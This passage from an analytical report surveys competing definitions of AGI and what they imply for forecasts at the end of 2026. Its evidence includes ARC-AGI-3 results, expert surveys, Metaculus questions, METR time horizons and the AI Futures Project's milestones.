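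Astra was also efficient. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions used by those who finished each level. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to still distinguish people from AI even after AI could solve the games.

This measure of efficiency counts only experience within a game. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. By his standard, the amount of training before the game also matters, and the number of moves Astra made does not measure it.

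ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that Astra meets this definition, because the games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales agrees that the test covers only "a very specific part of AGI". He told Information Age he was confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

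Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, does not believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That is a good argument against announcing that AGI has arrived, but it applies equally to denying it. Anyone who states a definition can at least begin to check whether a system meets it.

Astra is no longer exceptional on this test. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. These scores are comparable with Astra's higher score, listed there as 99.95%, not with its 62.7%.

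Some other models on the list have much less even scores. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the first version of the ARC puzzles and 81.7% on the second, but 2.6% on the third. All three versions aim to test the same underlying ability, but only the third is interactive. Doing well on the first two evidently did not enable the model to learn a game by playing it.

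### The ten-task test

Gary Marcus responded to Huang by pointing to a list of tasks that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of that year. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. They divide the tasks into three groups:

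- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel beyond its literal text; write an accurate and engaging obituary; master the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
- **Experts:** write a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases; produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description.
- **The most proficient people:** write a Pulitzer-calibre book; write an Oscar-calibre screenplay; make a Nobel-calibre discovery; turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

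The bet addresses the pooling problem by not allowing ten completely separate systems to split the tasks between them. Developers may still adapt a system to each task with modest resources, which Marcus and Brundage put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This is more lenient than the usual idea of a general system, which should need no engineering for a new task.

But the pass mark is very high. A system that did everything in the first two groups would have six points and would still need two from the last group. Nearly every human would fail. Marcus and Brundage say only that passing would be strong evidence of generality. That is reasonable, but a system that fails isn't necessarily less general than a person.

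When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem repeats this remark on a physics forum. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof resembles the tenth task, but to succeed at that task, a system would have to convert the proofs in 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. ARC-AGI-3 resembles a small-scale version of the video-game task. The list includes no physical tasks because the two men did not want advances in robotics to decide the bet.

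### How even are the best systems?

A system that can do a task may not do it reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so these figures probably exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions in general. They are still good evidence that single-try scores overstate reliability.

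Small error rates matter more in longer tasks. Suppose that a system gets each step of a project right 97% of the time, that its errors are independent, and that it never notices them. It will complete five steps without an error 86% of the time, 20 steps 54% of the time and 100 steps 5% of the time. Real systems catch some of their mistakes, but a project that depends on many small decisions is much harder than one would expect from its individual steps.

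This may help to explain the pattern that Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about the future of AI, found in August when it scored ten predictions from January. Several AI systems had achieved perfect scores at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, but AI clearly could not organise a wedding for 100 guests, and it was uncertain whether it could arrange a birthday party for 20 children and adults. The post attributes the difficulty with weddings to poor reliability and judgement. It predates Astra by three weeks, and newer models may do better. But its author also warns that the chosen tasks were easy to specify, which favours AI, so the comparison may overstate the models' abilities.

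AI systems' abilities also vary within a single profession. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Whether AI "can do AI research" therefore depends on which part of the work is meant.

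None of this counts against the pure breadth definition, under which a system can be very general and unreliable. It matters for versions that require competence, because they must define whether being able to do a task means succeeding at it once, usually or almost always. The models can do a wide range of tasks by any of these standards.

### "Barely competent" AGI

The advisory firm Forrester had the advantage of writing its definition of AGI in August 2025, before there was a particular model to judge. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. Forrester divides AGI into four stages and judges that Astra has reached the first.

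Forrester is most confident about tool-building, because Astra wrote small software libraries while playing the ARC games. Astra barely qualifies on learning, because what it learns disappears at the end of a session. Collaboration is the weakest area, because models can ask questions to clarify a goal but don't adapt to a colleague's preferences over months. The answer to Brockman's question about whether a system can learn from its user is therefore only a partial yes.

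Forrester's verdict goes further than its evidence supports. Forrester says that Astra is just over the threshold on two of its three criteria, yet concludes that Astra meets the whole definition. It also mentions the software libraries together with the 62.7% score, but ARC Prize observed Astra building them in a third setup, which let the model run its own code. Pooling results across setups is milder than pooling them across models, since the same model did everything, but it still credits Astra with a set of abilities that no single test run demonstrated. Much of the case also rests on games, which can't show whether a system can carry out connected tasks over several days, which Forrester's first stage also requires.

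### Evidence from the economy

Definitions based on effects need evidence from outside the models. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be a clearer sign of transformative AI than share prices. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about a point to real rates, so expected growth of 10% a year would mean real rates of around 10%.

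Real interest rates have risen by three or four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of the rise to spending on data centres, but they are still far below that level. He also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. Investors may be wrong about AI, so market rates are better evidence of what they expect than of what will happen. At most, the fall in yields suggests that investors did not see the releases as the start of an economic transformation.

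### The verdict under each definition

The verdicts below apply to the best AI systems at the end of 2026. Better tests could change several of these verdicts, even if the systems stayed the same.

| What AGI means | Do the best systems qualify? | Evidence that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth alone | Yes, to a high degree; earlier language models did to a lower one | They can attempt an open-ended range of tasks without separate training |
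| Breadth with a minimum of competence | Yes, unless the minimum includes high reliability | 96% to 98% on easy questions in one try, but 86% when consistency counts |
| Learning, collaborating and building tools across domains | Partly | Learning within a session, but little that carries over to the next |
| Acquiring any human skill as efficiently as people do | Not shown | Better than the typical person at ARC-AGI-3, which covers a small part of human skill |
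| Matching a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains | Unsettled | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with nothing for storing long-term memories |
| Equalling people at nearly all cognitive tasks | No | Weak visual perception and trouble organising long, practical projects |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Probably not | OpenAI's agents completed under half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided |
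| Doing eight of the ten tasks in the 2024 bet | Not yet | In September, Marcus knew of no success at any of them |
| Creating a $1 billion company | Not shown | Luria still called it hypothetical in September |
| Causing change on the scale of the industrial revolution | Not yet | Real interest rates are far below what such growth would imply |

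## How does the choice of definition change a forecast?

Most forecasts of AGI use threshold definitions that today's systems don't meet. The forecast date depends on how fast AI improves and how high the threshold is. Two people who expect the same rate of progress can therefore give dates years apart if they use different thresholds.

### One trend, several dates

An illustration with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose that AI can do half of all tasks today, so that the odds of its being able to do a randomly chosen task are even, or 1 to 1. Suppose also that these odds triple every year. After one year they are 3 to 1, which means that AI can do 75% of tasks, and after two years they are 9 to 1, or 90%. The table shows how long AI takes to reach higher shares, and how long it would take if the odds only doubled each year:

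| Share of tasks that counts as AGI | Odds needed | Years if the odds triple | Years if the odds double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 100% | Infinite | Never | Never |

The technology is the same in every row. If the odds that a system can do a given task triple every year, each extra nine in the definition, such as going from 99% to 99.9% of tasks, delays the forecast by about two years. A definition that requires literally every task is never met.

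A higher line also magnifies disagreements about the pace. If the odds triple each year instead of doubling, the date comes 1.2 years earlier with the line at 90%, but 3.7 years earlier with it at 99.9%. Differences in pace and definition can also cancel out. Someone who expects the odds to triple and requires 99.9% will name almost the same date as someone who expects them to double and requires 99%.

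Real progress may not follow such a neat curve, and the share of tasks a system can do depends on how one counts the tasks. But forecasters who use real definitions face the same choices, usually without numbers that make those choices easy to see.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

The largest survey of AI researchers' forecasts is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey was conducted in autumn 2023 among 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues during the previous year. Their answers predate three years of rapid progress, but in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues at RAND still described it as the most recent large survey of experts.

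Grace and colleagues asked about human-level performance in two ways. They asked 1,714 respondents to forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and 774 to forecast full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both, they told respondents to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

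Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves, with these results:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| FAOL | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 is hard to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. If anything, full automation of labor (FAOL) should come first, because it covers only tasks that people do as part of a job.

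Grace and colleagues found gaps of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022 as well, and they don't know the cause. Before forecasting FAOL, respondents had to consider four occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, and to name one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. They may also have pictured physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. Or they may have taken FAOL to mean that employers had actually replaced people with machines, despite being instructed otherwise. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake too, writing that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability.

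The forecast also depended on how the question was asked. Half of the respondents estimated how likely each milestone was within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The others estimated how many years it would take for each milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. For HLMI, the first group reached a 50% chance after 34 years and the second after 17. Grace and colleagues could not tell which format was more accurate, so they weighted both equally. The combined forecast of 2047 therefore falls between roughly 2057 and 2040. The gap between those two years is about 17 years, which is more than the 13 years by which the forecast had moved since 2022.

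Part of the survey is closer to a forecast of breadth, because Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 separate tasks. Respondents thought most of them would probably be feasible within ten years. They expected machines to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house in 17 years, and to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years. The 27-year estimate is slightly later than their date for HLMI, which is inconsistent, because HLMI requires machines to be able to do every task, including this one.

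In September 2026, three years after the survey, OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, while houses still needed electricians to wire them. The respondents had badly misjudged the order in which abilities would arrive, and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) both depend on which ability arrives last.

### Two questions on Metaculus

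On Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, two long-running questions replace phrases like "every task" with lists of tests. These lists are the questions' resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide when a question is over. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posted the easier question in January 2020. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* followed in August. Each has four criteria:

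| "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | Average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many fields, with at least 75% in every field |
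| Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admissions test, from images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a test called APPS on the first attempt |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car with robotic hands, from instructions written for people |

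One unified system has to meet all four criteria, so joining four specialised programs together wouldn't count. Either list still covers only a tiny sample of what people can do. The tests serve as indicators, on the assumption that a single system able to do such different things could do many others.

Manifold Markets' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the harder question on another forecasting site, can be settled if someone demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria or if a system's developers state confidently and credibly that it does. A committee of the question's author and two AI experts can also decide by majority vote. A company could therefore settle the question with a credible announcement. Brockman's remarks about Astra would not be enough, because he named no criteria.

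The median forecasts have moved a long way, and not always in the same direction:

| When Metaculus showed the forecast | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| After November 10, 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The forecast for the easier question, about a "weakly general" system, had already fallen much further. According to The Decoder, its median was 2050 in early 2020, and it later dropped from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. The question was still open after January 2026 had passed. The median had moved 20 months later, even though AI had improved enormously in the meantime.

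The likely explanation is that a single unmet criterion can keep the whole question from resolving. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, counted three of the four criteria as met: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd test by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4. Only the Atari game was left. He combined results from three different models, which the criteria don't allow, though a newer model could very probably pass all three tests.

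Not everyone agrees that AI has already passed the Turing test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that it was the hardest of the four criteria, because it is the only one in which someone is trying to make the machine fail. GPT-4.5 passed for a human in most conversations, but forecasters can still dispute whether the judges were as demanding as the prize's judges would have been.

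The Atari criterion may be unresolved partly because nobody has published a suitable test. Astra quickly learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that a current model might manage *Montezuma's Revenge*, although that game requires well-timed jumps and the ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based. The median date reflects both forecasters' views on AI and their guesses about whether anyone will run the test.

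Metaculus forecasts can also seem inconsistent with one another. Forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI to arrive 28 months after the first weakly general system, which they expected in September 2027. That puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the date they gave at the time for a "general" AI. Adding medians is only approximate, and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence. But the order could still make sense, because a "general" AI has to assemble a model car, and a superintelligence might be able to do nearly everything else before it can do that.

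### When will experts agree that AGI exists?

Another way to settle a forecast is to ask a panel for its verdict. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records).

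Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panellists estimated the probability that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They also gave the year in which they expected this to happen, if it did. For this question, AGI means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- **Performance:** in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
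- **Cost:** running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute fixed the human standard at 2025 performance. This partly answers Togelius's objection that technology keeps changing what counts as valuable work, because people who become more productive by using AI can't raise the standard.

The definition requires a system to do at least 90% of the tasks in every occupation. A system that did 99% of the work in every occupation except one, and 80% in that one, would fail. The forecast date therefore depends on the last occupation to reach 90%. In a footnote, the institute instead describes the question as being about AI that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Forecasters could reasonably give that version a different date, because it sets a higher standard of performance but doesn't require the system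 to reach 90% in every occupation.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median of 2047.

The 2050 date applies only if the panel agrees at some point this century, so reporting it as "experts expect AGI by 2050" makes the forecast seem several years earlier than it is. Combining the median answers gives about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, which is half of the 80% chance of agreement this century. The overall chance would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. This calculation is rough, because the medians of separate answers may not come from the same person.

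### What a breadth definition leaves to forecast

Under the pure breadth definition, AGI has no future arrival date, because systems are already AGI to some degree. Forecasters can still predict how far and how fast that degree will rise. The most direct way is to forecast the share of a fixed set of tasks that AI can do, as in the illustration with the odds.

OpenAI reported that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The odds of success rose from about 0.30 to 0.85, nearly tripling in seven months. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the success rate would reach 90% in early 2028, 99% in mid-2029 and 99.9% in the autumn of 2030.

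Two measurements are very weak evidence of a trend, and OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as they learned what the agents could do. A fixed set of tasks would avoid the second problem. But a manager can still learn more from this simple forecast than from a date for AGI, because a research team might change how it works at 90% and again at 99%.

Any measure of breadth depends on a pass mark, so the forecast does too, and an employer's pass mark can be hard to reach. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that staff at Epoch AI do in their jobs. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

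### The length of tasks

The best-known alternative to a date for AGI is METR's "time horizon", which measures how long the tasks are that an AI system can complete. METR's researchers work it out in four steps:

1. They time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimate the times they can't measure.
2. They have the AI system attempt the same tasks.
3. They fit a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time people take.
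4. They read off the task length at which that chance is 50%, or 80% for a stricter version.

A time horizon of five hours means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks like METR's that take a skilled person five hours. The system itself may take only minutes, and it can't necessarily do every job that takes a person five hours.

The original data, from March 2025, showed the longest time horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and METR (2026) found the same rate in January after revising its tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40. Progress then sped up, and by early March Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, up from five for the model released less than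 three months earlier.

METR's latest figures came out on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the models had reached the top of Cotra's range a month early.

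A forecaster can use these numbers to estimate a date for any task length. Getting from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year takes between five and six doublings. Systems would reach year-long tasks in the summer of 2028 at the recent pace, or in early 2030 at the older pace of one doubling every seven months.

The horizons are very uncertain. Cotra reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. One reason is that few people have done the longest tasks under test conditions. As of January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

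The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. A consistent error as large as the differences between the people tested would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time matters more for a forecast, because when horizons double every 3.6 months, an error by a factor of 2.3 shifts a predicted date by only about four months.

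Multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always raise its difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Developers can therefore extend a system from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the past trend reflects progress through this easier range. Outside it, the relationship between length and difficulty is close to regular, so the finding gives less reason to doubt the recent growth, which has happened at much greater lengths.

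A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in practice and 41 times as long as those Google saw.

A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by only about a year and a half, because 33 is about five doublings. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, since the horizon for real work at OpenAI lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the dates from the two measures will move steadily further apart. He estimated the horizons in his comparison from a general index of AI capabilities rather than measuring them directly, so the exact ratios deserve less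 weight than the direction.

METR's own results support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two new tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train a model on mathematics or code by checking its answers automatically, but they cannot check the choice of a research direction that way.

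The time horizon also leaves out breadth, because it measures the length of tasks a system can complete within one family of tasks. A system could have a one-year horizon in software and still be unable to do most other work. A forecaster interested in generality would need separate horizons for many kinds of task, and these could easily differ as much as Naam's figures do.

### Named milestones

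Forecasters can also avoid the word AGI by predicting particular abilities. The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder, Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI belong to a series of five milestones, which Todd lists:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace the entire software engineering staff of a leading AI project |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Fully automate AI research and development |
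| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the project's best human researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median researcher |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least match the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

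The first three are narrower than the last two, and a system could reach them while still bad at much of what people do. They matter to these forecasters because AI that does AI research could speed up everything after it.

Predicting even the first milestone requires a way to translate present measurements into the ability in question. The project used to rely on METR's time horizon, but in August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite length would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply the trend will accelerate, which can lead to vastly different dates. The group now prefers to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers' work and to extend that trend.

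Their dates have moved quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would exist before 2029. On November 10, after METR published its assessment of the speed-up at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

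They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own reports of how much AI adds to their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that comes with each gain on a general index of AI capabilities | July or December 2027 |
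| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate of the current speed-up | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so the group's forecast does not depend entirely on a runaway feedback loop. But the methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent studies would be. In August, the most aggressive version of the full model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's assessment implied only three months later. The forecasters acknowledge this failure but have not yet settled on what caused it.

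Several forecasters underestimated progress on specific measures in 2026. When the expert panel answered its questions in the spring, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. During the same period, Metaculus had still not announced a weakly general AI. Someone who followed only the Metaculus question might have found progress disappointing, while someone who followed time horizons would have found it faster than expected.

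### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions explain "some, but not all" of the disagreement about AGI timelines. One way to check this is to compare forecasts made by the same people or based on the same definition.

The same forecasters, with the same views about AI, can give very different dates for different targets. The median expert on the 2026 panel expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, but expected the panel to recognise AGI only in 2050, if it ever does so this century.

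Some of the variation comes from mixing up the three targets that Sarma and colleagues describe: capability, deployment and social transformation. HLMI and the Superhuman AI Researcher are about capability. The panel's definition of AGI is closer to deployment because it also requires the system to be on sale and reasonably cheap. A forecast about economic growth is about social transformation, and depends on customers and regulators as well as engineers.

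If the definition of AGI is demanding enough, AI can transform society before it counts as AGI. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach one of the top two levels, comparable to agriculture or to the rise of humans. Their median answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance that the panel will have recognised it by 2039. The comparison is rough because it sets averages against medians, but it suggests that some experts expect AI to transform society before it meets the panel's definition. For them, AGI by that definition would arrive too late to warn of the transformation.

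Forecasters disagree widely even when they use roughly the same definition. TED-AI and the panel's version of AGI both cover nearly all non-physical work, but TED-AI requires more skill because it has to match the top experts, not just professionals at the 90th percentile. The AI Futures forecasters still think TED-AI has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, more than two decades before the panel's median date for AGI. If definitions alone explained the difference, the forecasters' date for TED-AI would be later than the panel's date for AGI.

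The panel answered six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and its question also requires a low price, a product on the market and the agreement of most panellists. These differences could explain several years of the gap, but are unlikely to explain twenty. Todd uses almost the same milestones as the AI Futures group, but in early 2026 gave only about a 25% chance that AI would automate AI research before 2029. Sarma and colleagues likewise report that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

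The AI Futures forecasters and Naam disagree partly about how far progress on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to tasks that need judgement, which is a factual question that no definition can settle. The forecasters extend the recent trend in research taste and expect a fully automated researcher within about a year. Naam looks at the work that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google and sees a much slower trend. Further measurements of real work could show which forecast is closer to correct.

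## Why does the breadth definition dissatisfy both camps?

Both camps want the term AGI to mean more than a wide range of abilities. Those who expect transformation use it for AI that could remake the economy or endanger humanity. Many sceptics use it for a machine that understands what it is doing, or at least one that people can rely on in unfamiliar situations. The first camp therefore takes the claim that AGI arrived with the first language models to mean that the event it expected has already happened and changed little, while sceptics take it to mean that machines have met a standard they think is still far off.

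### "Why aren't things crazier?"

Todd calls it "rhetorically deflationary" to insist that we already have AGI. He expects people to respond, "If AGI is such a big deal, why aren't things crazier?" In his view, AI that could do almost everything a person can might cause explosive economic growth or disempower humanity, and he wants to warn people before that happens. He accepts that calling Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI helps to show how much more general it is than earlier systems. His objection is to what listeners will infer about the future:

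1. People warned that AGI would change everything.
2. AGI is here.
3. Not much has changed.
4. So the warnings were wrong.

The meaning of "AGI" changes between the first two steps. The warnings were about machines that could do nearly all human work, but the second step is true only if a wide range of abilities is enough to count as AGI. Someone who hears the term in a headline has no way to notice the change.

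Jensen Huang's claim in March 2026 that AI had achieved AGI invites this inference. According to the trade magazine R&D World, his example was an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app, which is popular for a while and then "kind of dies away". In the same interview, he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building his company, Nvidia, at 0%.

Roytburg reports that Nvidia's shares fell 0.3% after that interview, and 2% on the first trading day after Huang declared AGI again in September. She concludes that either investors don't believe him or the price already reflected AGI. They may also have found the word uninformative. Shares in CoreWeave, a computing company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15% on the same day in September, which Gil Luria takes as a response to OpenAI's new model, Astra. Investors may well have reacted to what Astra can do and ignored what Huang called it.

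The label can also mislead people in the opposite direction. Forrester advises companies to write "competent AGI" on the whiteboard in place of "frontier model", and says this should change what they discuss at their next planning meeting. But Astra can do the same things under either name. Managers who change their plans because of the name must be assuming something about AGI that Astra's abilities don't show.

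Someone who holds the breadth definition can reply that a warning should describe the danger directly. A warning about AI that automates AI research, for example, doesn't need the word AGI. Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), says that since generality has been achieved, "now we can proceed to new questions". Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, recommends vivid milestones, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. People can also give warnings while others are announcing AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that on the day of Huang's September post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

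This reply answers the faulty inference but doesn't remove Todd's practical problem. The public has heard years of warnings that use the word AGI, and few people know the suggested replacements. Todd notes that almost all searches are for "AI" and "AGI". If the word comes to mean a chatbot, many people will never connect the old warnings with the systems they were about.

### Should the definition include most people?

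Some people who fear advanced AI think that demanding definitions do more damage to the warning than permissive ones. The LessWrong post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* makes this case. If AGI must be able to do anything that any human can do, it must equal Einstein at physics and other geniuses in their own fields. Almost no person could meet that standard. Yet people present it as the human level, and then say that AGI is far away because current models fall short of it. The poster thinks this hides a "deeply worrying" rate of progress and proposes a series of labels instead:

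| Label | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Baby AGI | Solve new problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average |
| Weak AGI | Reason at the human level, perhaps without long-term memory, perception or continued learning |
| Strong AGI | Do everything the average person can do on a computer |
| Weak artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Match the best humans |
| Strong ASI | Far exceed the best humans |

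The poster said that baby AGI clearly existed already and that weak AGI seemed almost here. The poster ended by warning of what will happen "if we keep saying 'it's not AGI' until it flattens us".

One commenter reverses the post's title: *On the contrary, if your AGI definition includes most humans, it sucks*. The commenter argues that everything interesting humanity does depends on abilities most people lack, so baby AGI has little to do with the dangers people discuss. The commenter adds that people who have read for years that AGI will kill everyone will naturally assume "AGI" means the thing they read about, and that current AI is not what people meant by the word in the 15 years before language models. The poster replies that those dangers come from superintelligence, which is the subject of Bostrom's book and the cause of extinction in the scenario *AI 2027*.

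History gives each side some support. Bostrom defined superintelligence separately in 1997, but Gubrud, in the earliest known use of "advanced AGI", expected machines that merely rivalled the human brain to upset the military balance by replacing people. The term was therefore associated with enormous consequences from the start, even at the human level. The commenter's point about exceptional abilities is less convincing, because most paid work requires only ordinary abilities, and a machine that had all of those could put a great many people out of work without being exceptional at anything.

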